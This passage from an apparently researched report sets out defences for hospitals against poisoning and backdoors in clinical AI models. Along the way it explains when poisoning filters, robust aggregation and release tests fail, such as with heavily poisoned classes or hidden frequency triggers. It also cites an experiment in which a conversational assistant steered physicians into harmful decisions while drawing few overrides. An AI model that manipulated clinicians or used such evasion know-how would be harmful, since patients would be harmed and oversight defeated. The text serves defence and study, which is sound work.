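Hospitals can ask vendors for specific evidence about the measures that only vendors can take. A claim that a model is "adversarially robust" means little unless the vendor also reports the size of the perturbation, the accuracy lost on clean images, and whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence. Eniolade writes that when security evaluations happen at all, hospitals often leave them to vendors, who use their own criteria that the hospitals cannot inspect.

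## Protecting training data and model updates

Checks at the time of use do little to help once a model has learned from false records, so the hospital or vendor has to catch those records before the new version goes live. For example, if a group of hospitals retrains its pneumonia model every year on recent chest X-rays, staff can look for tampering when records enter the training set, before training starts, when the hospitals combine their updates, and before release.

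### Data intake

A record's provenance is a verifiable account of where it came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping this account in a signed ledger to which people can only add entries. Whoever corrects a label signs the correction, and the old label stays in the ledger. The training software checks the database's certificate before each run, and if the check fails, staff stop the training and audit the whole database. As with signed scans, a signature does not guarantee that an entry is true, but if some labels later turn out to be false, staff can list everything else that the same account entered.

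Restricting write access to the training set reduces the number of people who could enter false data. Clinicians need to write to the health record, but few need to write to the training set. The hospital can copy records into the training set on a fixed date and give the training software read-only access to the copy. Someone other than the labeler should approve each batch.

The hospital can also limit how much of the training data any one person labels. If it assigns X-rays to readers at random and lets nobody label more than 10% of any patient group, one dishonest reader can flip only about a tenth of that group's pneumonia labels. In the experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, the harm to the targeted group grew as the attacker flipped more of its labels, so a lower limit reduces the harm one reader can do. The limit has to apply within each group, because a specialist who labels 2% of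 the whole archive may label most of the children's X-rays. A limit gives much less protection against a backdoor, because about 20 records were enough to plant the trigger in the sepsis example and no practical limit is that low.

A second reader who cannot see the original labels can find false labels, but checking a random sample is inefficient. Suppose the archive holds X-rays of 1,000 children, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and an attacker has changed 50 of the pneumonia labels to "no finding". The archive now has 950 "no finding" labels, and a second reader who checks 60 of them at random will find about three false ones. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases even in expert panels, so three disagreements in 60 would look normal.

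A second reader can find false labels more efficiently by checking the images on which the label and an older version of the model disagree. Suppose 50 of 950 labels are false, and the older version detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. It will flag 45 of the false labels and 90 of the true ones. A third of the flagged images then have false labels, so a reader who checks 30 of them will find about ten. The older version must predate the attack, and a second reading does not help if someone has forged the image itself.

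A hospital that buys its model cannot apply these protections to the vendor's data. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), outside suppliers' data governance and model integrity are difficult to verify. The NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier that never checked for compromised data could honestly certify this, so the hospital should also ask what checks the supplier ran.

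### Filtering out poisoned records

The simplest filter removes outliers, records far from the average of their class. It would catch a lactate of 300 but would probably miss an X-ray with a small white square in one corner, because nearly all the pixels are normal. Two better-known methods therefore train a network on the suspect data and examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each image. The network may give a backdoored pneumonia X-ray labelled "normal" the same answer as a truly normal X-ray, but its activations for the two tend to differ.

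Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, condenses each image's activations to a few numbers and splits the images into two clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the images in the smaller one may be poisoned. The method needs a size threshold because it always produces two clusters, even from clean data.

Spectral signatures, the other method, finds the direction v in which the activations of one class vary most. Each image gets the score

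s = ((a − average a) · v)²,

where a is its list of activations. Suppose that, measured along v, nine genuine images have a value of 0 and one poisoned image has a value of 10. The average is 1, so the genuine images score 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. One common version removes the 15% of images with the highest scores in each class and retrains, according to *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024).

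*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and on everyday photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The trigger was a white square three pixels wide, which made the model classify X-rays containing it as "normal". Activation clustering flagged a cluster only if it held at most 35% of the images in its class.

| Images | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Poisoned images caught by clustering | AUC of spectral score |
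|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| Photographs | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| Photographs | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| Photographs | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

Clustering worked almost perfectly on X-rays, but both methods failed on photographs when half of the target class was poisoned. The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed, since neither half would have counted as small. Tamang has no explanation for the spectral failure, but the small example above suggests one. If five of the ten images are poisoned, the average is 5 and every image scores 25, so the scores can't separate poisoned images from clean ones.

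Whether these filters work therefore depends on the poisoned share of the class, which can be high even when the attacker adds few images. If an archive holds 100 genuine cases of a rare disease, an attacker trying to make the model overdiagnose it would need only 54 poisoned images to exceed the 35% limit. The filter can more easily catch an attempt to hide a disease among thousands of normal X-rays.

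These X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, and a white square is about the easiest trigger to find. *FIBA* (2021) describes an attack on medical imaging models that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. The attack resisted several defences on three tasks, including classifying skin lesions and outlining kidney tumours. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) describes another frequency attack. Spectral signatures flagged 6% of the poisoned images and 7.3% of the clean ones, so choosing images at random would have worked about as well. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of a backdoor planted by changing only labels. Clustering and the original spectral method failed to stop it, but SPECTRE, a later spectral method that poisoned images distort less easily, had moderate to high success.

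Filters can also remove clean data. In two of Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned photographs, clustering flagged at least 3% of the images. A filter that always discards the most unusual 15% of each class will discard records from some patients with unusual anatomy or rare forms of a disease. Sending flagged records for a second reading is safer than deleting them automatically.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little against a rare trigger.

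### Combining updates from several hospitals

In federated learning, the coordinator sees only the hospitals' updates, so it cannot inspect or filter their records. Suppose five hospitals propose changing one weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −10. The average is −1.2, so a single malicious or faulty hospital has reversed the direction of the update. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, is 1.0. Methods that limit the effect of extreme updates are called robust aggregation, and the simplest takes the median of the proposed changes to each weight separately.

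If the attacker were instead an honest children's hospital whose patients really do require a change of 3.0, the average would be 1.4, but the median would still be 1.0. It would be 1.0 even if the hospital had sent 30, so the median doesn't reflect how different the hospital's patients are.

Rare diseases make this conflict worse. If only the children's hospital sees a certain disease, the other four have no reason to change a weight that matters only for that disease, so they all send zero and the median is zero. Taking the median would also block a backdoor whose trigger appears at one hospital, because a rare disease and a rare trigger look the same in the numbers alone. *FedPCA* (2025) reports a similar problem with methods that use the model's errors, since the loss is high both for hospitals with rare cases and for those with wrong labels. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024)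 calls this a "fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness".

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect on real hospital data. In one federation, four hospitals predicted heart disease, and the smallest, in Switzerland, had 30 training patients. With no attacker, the median gave the Swiss hospital about half the influence it would have had with an equal vote. Yet average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. A median weighted by each hospital's number of patients gave the Swiss hospital no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted average.

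In a second federation, where six centres classified skin lesions, the median discounted the largest centre instead. The geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, raised the smallest centre's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3%, while overall balanced accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. These rules therefore penalise hospitals whose updates are unusual, including large ones.

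Weighting each centre's update by its sample size creates another danger. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the images, so a weighted median adopted its update. When that centre was the attacker, accuracy fell to about 12%. Malkani recommends ignoring sample sizes when identifying outliers.

Some methods are also unsuitable for small federations. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker. With four hospitals and two attackers, none of the robust rules that Malkani examined is valid.

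Centred clipping is a promising compromise that moves an extreme update towards a reference point instead of ignoring it. In the example with five hospitals, with a reference of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the children's hospital's 3.0 becomes 1.5 and the average becomes 1.1. The attacker's −10 becomes 0.5 and the average becomes 0.9. Both updates still affect the average, but their influence is limited. In Malkani's tests without an attacker, unweighted clipping stayed within about 0.2 points of ordinary averaging on the skin data and on a set of breast cancer data, and it did 2.5 points better on the heart data. When the largest member attacked, the attack itself lowered performance by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data but by 8.7 on the breast cancer data. Losing that member's honest data often lowered performance more than the attack did.

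Robust rules can make a subtle attack worse. In one test on the heart data, the malicious hospital kept its update within the normal spread of honest ones. The attack barely affected the worst-served hospital under ordinary averaging, but cut its accuracy by 9.5 points under the median. Malkani used simple models and did not test backdoors with triggers, so the results do not show how well these rules would protect a deep network from such a backdoor.

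A coordinator could look for other evidence before discarding an unusual update. If it holds independently labelled X-rays of children, it can use them to compare the shared model with and without the children's hospital's update. An update that improves results for children without worsening them for other patients deserves more weight than it would get based only on its distance from the other updates, although it could still contain a backdoor.

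### Differential privacy against a few poisoned records

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Developers use it mainly to stop people from working out whose data trained a model, but the same limit applies to a record that an attacker has planted. Training has this property, with privacy budget ε, if for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

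P(training produces a model in S, given one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(training produces a model in S, given the other).

Differentially private training adds random noise so that changing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If an attacker changes k records, the factor is at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to prove a limit on the damage, even when the attacker knows all the data and the training method but not the noise values.

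Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that misses a certain kind of tumour. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and three can raise it to at most 2%. With seven, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so there is no guarantee. Reducing ε to 0.1 extends the guarantee to 69 records, but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Most deep learning with differential privacy uses a slightly weaker form of it, which gives a weaker guarantee.

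The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the effect of each record on each training step and then adds noise. In the sepsis example, a correct record raised the lactate weight by 0.021, while a flipped label lowered it by 0.079. With a cap of 0.02, each would move the weight by 0.02, so the flipped label would no longer have a larger effect than the correct record.

In practice, this can protect against far more poisoned records than the formula guarantees. *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for testing how defences interact, reports an attack with 67 poisoned records that succeeded 98.9% of the time without protection and 2.0% with ε = 1. The formula guarantees nothing for 67 records. Even with ε = 8, the attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time, which suggests that the cap accounted for much of the protection. With 3,367 poisoned records, the defence made no difference.

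In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) also found that the defence worked best against small attacks. On everyday photographs with 10% of one class poisoned, DP-SGD could keep attack success to 1% or less, while accuracy fell from 91.2% without protection to 88.7%. But the outcome depended heavily on the cap and other training settings, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Razmi and colleagues acknowledge that the cap would be hard to choose without knowing the attack. Medical evidence is scarcer. The attack tests listed in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) concern attempts to extract patients' data, not poisoning.

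Differential privacy does not identify false records, so a model can still learn a false pattern that many records share. This can happen if someone has flipped half the pneumonia labels for children. Differential privacy also limits what the model learns from accurate records. If the archive has only five genuine cases of a disease, a guarantee strong enough to stop five poisoned records from changing the model also stops the model from learning much from those five cases.

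### A locked test before release

Some false records will get into the training data, so hospitals should test the finished update on cases that its contributors cannot alter. A separate team collects these cases and confirms each diagnosis from evidence such as a biopsy, a culture or a fresh reading by clinicians who have not seen the recorded label. Copying diagnoses from the health record is not enough, because an attacker may have changed them there too. The team stores the cases outside the training system and gives developers only the results. It also limits how often developers can run the test, since they could otherwise adjust the model until it passed.

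The team should run the new and current versions on the same cases, at the alert threshold clinicians will use, and compare their sensitivity (the share of sick patients each version detects) within each patient group. If the new version does clearly worse for any group, the hospitals keep the current version while they investigate, even if the overall score has improved.

How small a fall the test can detect depends on the number of confirmed cases in the group. Suppose sensitivity has been 90% and the team wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (the power). The usual approximation is

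n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86.

The group therefore needs about 86 patients with confirmed disease, not counting healthy patients. This calculation assumes that the old sensitivity of 90% is known exactly. If the team had to estimate the old and new sensitivities from separate samples, it would need about 199 cases in each.

The next table shows how smaller sets perform. Each alarm level keeps the chance of falsely reporting a fall at or below 2.5%, which is half of the 5% total. The other half is reserved for falsely reporting a rise.

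| Confirmed cases in the group | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% | Chance of noticing a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 12% | 83% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 20% | 98% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 56% | Over 99% |
| 86 | 15 or more | 76% | Over 99% |

The last row shows 76% rather than 80% because the formula is approximate and the number of patients must be a whole number. Even ten cases would usually reveal crude sabotage that made a model miss half of a group's sick patients, but would almost never reveal a fall of ten percentage points.

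If a disease affects 1 in 100 members of a group, a hospital needs about 8,600 people from that group to find 86 cases. If the group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, that requires about 172,000 patients. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 members, it requires over 17 million. Hospitals can pool their cases or collect them over several years, but a test that takes years to assemble is little use for an annual update. In Malkani's breast cancer data, the test sets included four deaths in the southern United States, two in Europe and one in Canada. Under one attack, the southern group's score fell by 14 to 17 points in several tests, but Malkani declined to call this a finding because it rested on four deaths.

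Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 17 separate groups and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless update has about a one in three chance of appearing to harm at least one group. A stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but requires more cases per group. When a group is too small for either threshold, the team should report the number of misses and the uncertainty rather than write that it found no difference.

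Testing a model, on however many cases, will not reveal a backdoor if none of the cases contains the trigger. With 1% of the training images poisoned, Tamang's X-ray models were on average 86.9% accurate on ordinary test images, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data. They would have passed a release test and then called almost any X-ray of pneumonia normal once someone added the white square. Testers can add marks to copies of the images, but they would have to guess the right one. Neural Cleanse, a detection method, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class, but it failed to detect the attack in *Wicked Oddities* (2024) when a tenth of the target class was poisoned.

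## Monitoring, clinical review and recovery

Staff may still notice a poisoned model update after its release, because the model then processes data from thousands of real patients instead of a few hundred test cases. But staff won't know most of those patients' true diagnoses for some time, so early monitoring has to rely on indirect signs.

### Signals from a running model

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing in advance what to monitor, including missing data, alert volume, how often clinicians override the model, and error rates by patient group. The table lists the main signals, with approximate delays that depend on how many patients the hospital sees.

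| Signal | Usual delay | Attack it could reveal | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes to days | Crude tampering with many files | New scanner, new laboratory analyser, changed settings |
| Distribution of scores | Days to weeks | Perturbations added to many images, a poisoned update | Seasonal illness, different patients, new scanner |
| Alert rate by group | Weeks | Flipped labels in a fairly large group | Seasonal illness, new referral rules |
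| Clinician overrides | Hours to weeks | Errors that staff can see for themselves | Too many alerts, new staff, a changed guideline |
| Disagreement with another model | Same day, if both models run | Poisoning of one model or version | A deliberate change to the update, or a scanner that suits one model better |
| Confirmed diagnoses by group | Days for a blood culture, months or years for some cancers | Any attack that causes enough wrong diagnoses | Changes in who gets tested or followed up |

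Monitoring software typically compares recent data with an older reference set. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one such system, CheXstray, which combines file details, image features and the model's scores into a single measure of drift. This method can detect changes that affect many patients, but an intruder who alters one scan a week will not noticeably shift any average, and a backdoor has no effect until someone uses its trigger.

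Most shifts in a model's scores will have a routine explanation. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* mentions new batches of reagent, new analysers and changes in how staff code diagnoses or collect samples. A log of such changes is the first thing to check. If scores shifted on the day a new scanner arrived, and only for its images, the scanner is the likely cause.

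Alert rates can reveal an attack on one group before anyone has a confirmed diagnosis. In the invented pneumonia example, poisoning raised missed cases from 10 to 60 in the target group of 1,000 patients. Alerts in this group fell from 180, half of them false alarms, to 130. Across all 10,000 patients, alerts fell only from 1,800 to 1,750, which could easily be chance.

A CUSUM chart, which some earlier work has applied to clinical AI, adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to ignore. For each batch of 100 patients from the group,

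S_new = the larger of 0 and S_old + (18 − alerts) − 2.

The expected number of alerts is 18, and 2 is an allowance for chance. If the alarm goes off when S reaches 15, ordinary variation will trigger it roughly once in 350 batches. With the poisoned model, S rises by about 3 per batch, so the alarm usually goes off after five or six batches. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, a tenth of them from this group, would be warned in about a month.

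The end of winter could produce the same warning, because a sound model would also raise 130 alerts if the share of the group with pneumonia fell from 10% to just under 4%. Comparing the figures with the same month in earlier years helps, but an unusually mild season can still look like an attack.

Standard thresholds may be too loose for this purpose. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10% or when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25. The index divides scores into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

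(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

With two bands, alert and no alert, the attack on the target group gives a PSI of 0.02. Narrower bands would raise the PSI to about 0.08 if the 50 newly missed patients all moved from a band that held 9% of the group to one that held 5%. The model's accuracy in the group falls from 90% to 85%. Neither change would cross its threshold, although the model now misses most of the group's pneumonia.

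Confirmed diagnoses are better evidence, but they arrive late. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect monitoring may miss changes that matter to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires true diagnoses that hospitals may not have. A clinician can supply some of them sooner by re-reading a sample of cases, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits of radiologists' reports are not available for such software, and users report too few problems with medical devices for hospitals to rely on those reports.

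The sample should be large enough within each group to reveal an attack on that group. In the pneumonia example, a reader who checks 100 random X-rays that the poisoned model called healthy will find about two cases of pneumonia, compared with one before the attack. If all 100 come from the target group, the reader will find about seven.

Abtahi and colleagues usually estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months, but they give three to five years for a poisoned transplant model because the US performs only about 40,000 transplants a year and the outcomes take years to appear. These are expert estimates, and they vary within the paper, which elsewhere gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems. A hospital that tracked alerts by patient group could probably find a crude attack sooner, but the longer estimates seem plausible for a subtle attack on a small group.

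### Comparison with earlier versions and other vendors' models

Comparing two model versions on the same X-rays greatly reduces the effect of seasonal illness. Suppose two clean versions of the pneumonia model disagree on 50 of the target group's 1,000 X-rays, and each version flags pneumonia in 25 of those. After a poisoned update, the older version flags pneumonia in about a further 50 X-rays that the new version classifies as healthy. The disagreements now split about 75 to 25, which would almost never happen by chance if both versions were equally likely to flag pneumonia. The vendor may have deliberately made the new version less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it can confirm whether it did, and such a change should affect every group.

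Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader form of this comparison using MEDLEY, a framework that two of them helped to develop. MEDLEY runs several different models and shows clinicians where the models disagree, instead of merging their answers into one. To protect a radiology model, the hospital would run the current version, the two previous versions and models from other vendors. It would measure how often these models normally disagree, and staff would then look for disagreement that rises suddenly or is concentrated in one patient group or one kind of decision.

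In MEDLEY, the pattern of disagreement between models is meant to suggest its cause. If one vendor's model departs from all the others, that model is suspect. If the current models agree with each other but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed. Abtahi and colleagues describe all of these arrangements as unvalidated. They have not assessed how much computing MEDLEY would need, and they leave open how many alerts it would raise and how many would be false.

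The second rule could also fail in one of their own scenarios. If recruits put false histories into the health record and the hospital retrains all its models on the resulting notes, the new models may share an error. They would agree with each other and differ from the older versions, so staff who followed the rule would conclude that nothing was wrong.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and training data are unlikely to share a weakness. This is reasonable for a hospital's own archive, but products from different vendors may use the same foundation model. Comparing models' outputs is also a weak defense against transferable evasion attacks and forged scans, which can fool every model at once.

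Disagreement between models would be a weak sign of a backdoor, because a few triggered cases would be lost among the ordinary ones. A hospital with 200 X-rays a day and a 5% disagreement rate already has ten disagreements a day to review. Comparing models is better suited to finding an attack on a whole group of patients. For that, the hospital could run an older version overnight on the past month's images, if its contract lets it keep one, instead of running every model on every patient as they arrive.

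Some models also make it easier to check how they reached an answer. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that turns a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. They expect poisoning to be immediately visible as landmarks in anatomically impossible places, but they report no test of this. An attacker could also move a landmark by a millimetre or two and keep it within the normal range.

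### How often clinicians catch altered images

Keeping a clinician in the loop, as is commonly advised, works as a safeguard only if the clinician notices when something is wrong. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a model to recognise breast cancer, using images from 1,284 women, then used generative adversarial networks to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and erase it from others. Of the 363 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, 251 (69.1%) misled it once altered. Erasing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images and adding it worked on 209 of 319.

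Five breast radiologists then completed five sessions. They looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were genuine, then judged another 100 without being told they were also genuine. In the third session they sorted 436 images, half altered, into real, fake or unsure. They then trained by studying 100 altered images beside the originals, and sorted 440 new images in the final session. The table gives the results of the two sorting sessions.

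| Radiologist's experience | Altered images caught, before training | After training | Genuine images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists detected between 29% and 71% of the altered images, with no clear link to experience. Training helped two of them, but one of the two then rejected more genuine images. It made the least experienced radiologist worse at finding altered images.

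Even the best of these readers could not screen a hospital's images for tampering. Before training, she called 6% of genuine mammograms fake. If one mammogram in 1,000 had been altered, she would reject about 60 genuine ones for every 1,000 she read and have a 71% chance of catching the altered one.

The study does not show how many diagnoses would have changed, because the radiologists judged only whether each image was real. In practice, they could also have checked earlier mammograms and the patient's notes. A woman whose mammogram shows a false tumour will probably have more scans or a biopsy, which should reveal the mistake, but one whose tumour has been erased from the image may have no further tests until her next screening.

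Making a convincing fake chest X-ray no longer requires a specially trained network. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose image generators, from OpenAI and Google, to make 1,280 X-rays showing diseases such as pneumonia. Four radiologists recognised 45% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic. They recognised 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray of a healthy person. A fraudster who wants to make a healthy patient appear ill would probably use the second method.

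Warning radiologists about fake X-rays helped them spot the fakes in one experiment. In the earlier study, where 41% of 17 radiologists noticed synthetic images unprompted, average accuracy reached 75% once they knew the set contained some, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Individual scores on those images ranged from 58% to 92%, again with no link to years of experience. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. Hospitals can teach staff to look for these signs, but newer generators may not leave them, and nobody can stay suspicious of every X-ray for years.

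### Over-reliance on automated advice

A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice may have only its argument to go on, whereas a radiologist examining an image can see the evidence directly. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, the October 2026 experiment in which harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, is the clearest evidence of how much this can matter. The physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, and all had expertise in the kind of case they were given. Each physician used the same model under both conditions without knowing which was which, so differences in skill between physicians cannot explain the result.

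The experiment covered 2,485 decision points at which the assistant had a target. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Harmful decisions rose by an adjusted 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). However, the cases were exercises, and a physician at the bedside could re-examine the patient or ask a colleague.

Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. Clinicians override advice that they think is wrong, so an assistant that persuades them to accept bad advice will produce few overrides. A hospital that treated a low override rate as a sign of safety could therefore miss manipulation that puts patients at risk.

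Bad AI advice can mislead doctors even when no assistant is arguing with them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and for one group the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, which is more training than most hospitals could offer their whole staff. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the 44 physicians chose to consult the model, and that those who received the flawed recommendations did significantly worse.

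Bad AI advice may harm beginners more than good advice helps them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Clinical review catches fewer of a poisoned model's errors when clinicians defer to the model. Suppose the model misses 60 pneumonia cases in the target group, and a radiologist working alone would find 90% of pneumonia cases. If she reads every X-ray properly, she will catch 54 of the 60. If she accepts the model's "no finding" without a proper look half the time, she will catch 27. There is still a clinician in the loop, but 33 patients will go home undiagnosed instead of six.

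Having clinicians judge a case before they see the model's output can reduce this problem. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect appeared in physicians as well as laypeople, and was particularly strong when the model's explanation came first. A hospital can, for example, have the radiologist record a finding before the software shows its own. This loses some of the time the model saves, so it may be practical only for a random sample of patients and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

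The doctor should also avoid giving a chatbot their conclusion when asking for a second opinion, since the chatbot may adopt it. Agreement between a doctor and a model is good evidence only if the two answers were reached independently. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models (2026)* reports that after GPT-4o had received misleading context, it included the correct final diagnosis in 42% of cases when clinicians told it they were unsure, up from 27%.

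### Recovery after a suspected attack

When signs point to an attack, the hospital should first stop the model from affecting more patients. It can suspend the model or restrict its use, for example to adults if the errors seem to affect only children. Restriction is reasonable when the cause is clear, but a poisoned model may contain other faults. The hospital should decide beforehand who can switch the model off at night and what evidence they need. They should not have to wait for proof of sabotage, which could take months, because a model that misses most pneumonia in children is unsafe whatever the cause.

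Next, staff switch to a manual procedure, which they need to have prepared because suspending a model can create a lot of work. If the pneumonia model had been reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist, suspending it would return about 8,250 of every 10,000 X-rays to the radiologists. At two minutes each, that is 275 hours of reading. The hospital might have to read emergency patients' X-rays first, bring in outside radiologists and postpone routine work. For a sepsis score, nurses could go back to a paper checklist if they still know how to use it.

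Investigators should copy the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because reinstalling the software could destroy the only proof of what happened. The evidence includes the model file, its settings, the inputs and outputs, the training data and the record of who changed what. For a language model, it also includes the documents and conversation the model was processing. Since the attacker may be an employee, someone outside the team that runs the model should hold the copies. The hospital also needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep logs and hand them over. Abtahi and colleagues warn that vendors have legal and reputational reasons to deny or conceal a compromise, and that contracts can block a detailed investigation of their models.

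The hospital can then restore a trusted version of the model. Restoring the weights alone may not be enough, because the model's output also depends on alert thresholds, data-preparation code and other software. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* therefore recommends that each clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software used to build it.

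Reverting to the previous version fails if that version was trained on the same false records. Suppose a hospital retrains its model every January and in December 2026 discovers labels that someone altered in June 2025. The January 2026 version is poisoned, so the hospital restores the one from January 2025. If investigators later find that the same person also altered labels in June 2024, that version is poisoned too, and the hospital has to go back to January 2024. More frequent retraining produces more poisoned versions. If an attack goes unnoticed for a year and the hospital retrains every three months, about four versions will be poisoned. A hospital that keeps only the last version or two may have no clean one left.

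Reverting to an older version of the model may cause other problems, for example poor performance on a scanner bought since that version was in use. The older version should pass the current release test before it goes back into use, although this cannot rule out a backdoor. If the vendor built the product on a poisoned foundation model, every version may be poisoned, and the hospital will have to keep working manually or use a different product. Reverting also does not stop evasion attacks, which alter the model's inputs, so the hospital has to close the route the attacker used to reach those inputs.

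Staff can look for harmed patients by running a trusted older version of the model on the stored images from the affected period and re-reading those on which the two versions disagree. In the target group, the poisoned update classified 870 patients as healthy, and the older version would flag about 75 of them for pneumonia. Re-reading those 75 should reveal most of the 50 cases that the update missed, but not the ten or so that both versions miss. If the images were altered, rerunning the model will give the same wrong answer, so staff need the scanner's original files or a new scan.

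Review should start with the patients who can still benefit from it. A patient whose pneumonia the model missed last winter has probably recovered, been diagnosed elsewhere or died, but a cancer missed at the same time may still be treatable. Staff should also look for patients the model wrongly classified as ill, since they may be taking drugs they do not need. If an AI agent deleted allergies from patient records or added false diagnoses, someone has to correct each record by hand. Other hospitals that use the model need to hear about the problem early, even if the law does not require a report.

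Retraining is the last step in recovery. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists retraining, recalibrating, restricting and withdrawing the model as possible responses to declining performance. Retraining on recent data makes sense for ordinary drift, but after an attack that data may be poisoned, and retraining promptly could teach the next version the same errors.

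The team should re-check every label from the suspect account or period, including "healthy" labels for patients whom the poisoned model cleared without further tests. It should correct the health record as well as the training file, or the next export will bring the false entries back. It should also retrain the model from weights saved before the attack, in case later ones contain a backdoor. The new version can then run alongside the manual procedure for a few weeks before clinicians see its answers again.

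## What regulators require

A company that has retrained a poisoned model may need a regulator's permission before hospitals can use the new version. The law also affects how much security the company must build in from the start and who must be told about an attack. As of December 2026, general cybersecurity duties for medical devices apply in both the US and the EU, but most of the texts that specifically mention poisoning and evasion are advisory or do not apply yet.

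### Cybersecurity duties for devices in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including most software that diagnoses disease. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, sets legal requirements for "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. Under FDA's guidance on the law, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), having a USB port is enough to count as able to connect to the internet. Almost any AI product that reads scans from a hospital archive would therefore be a cyber device.

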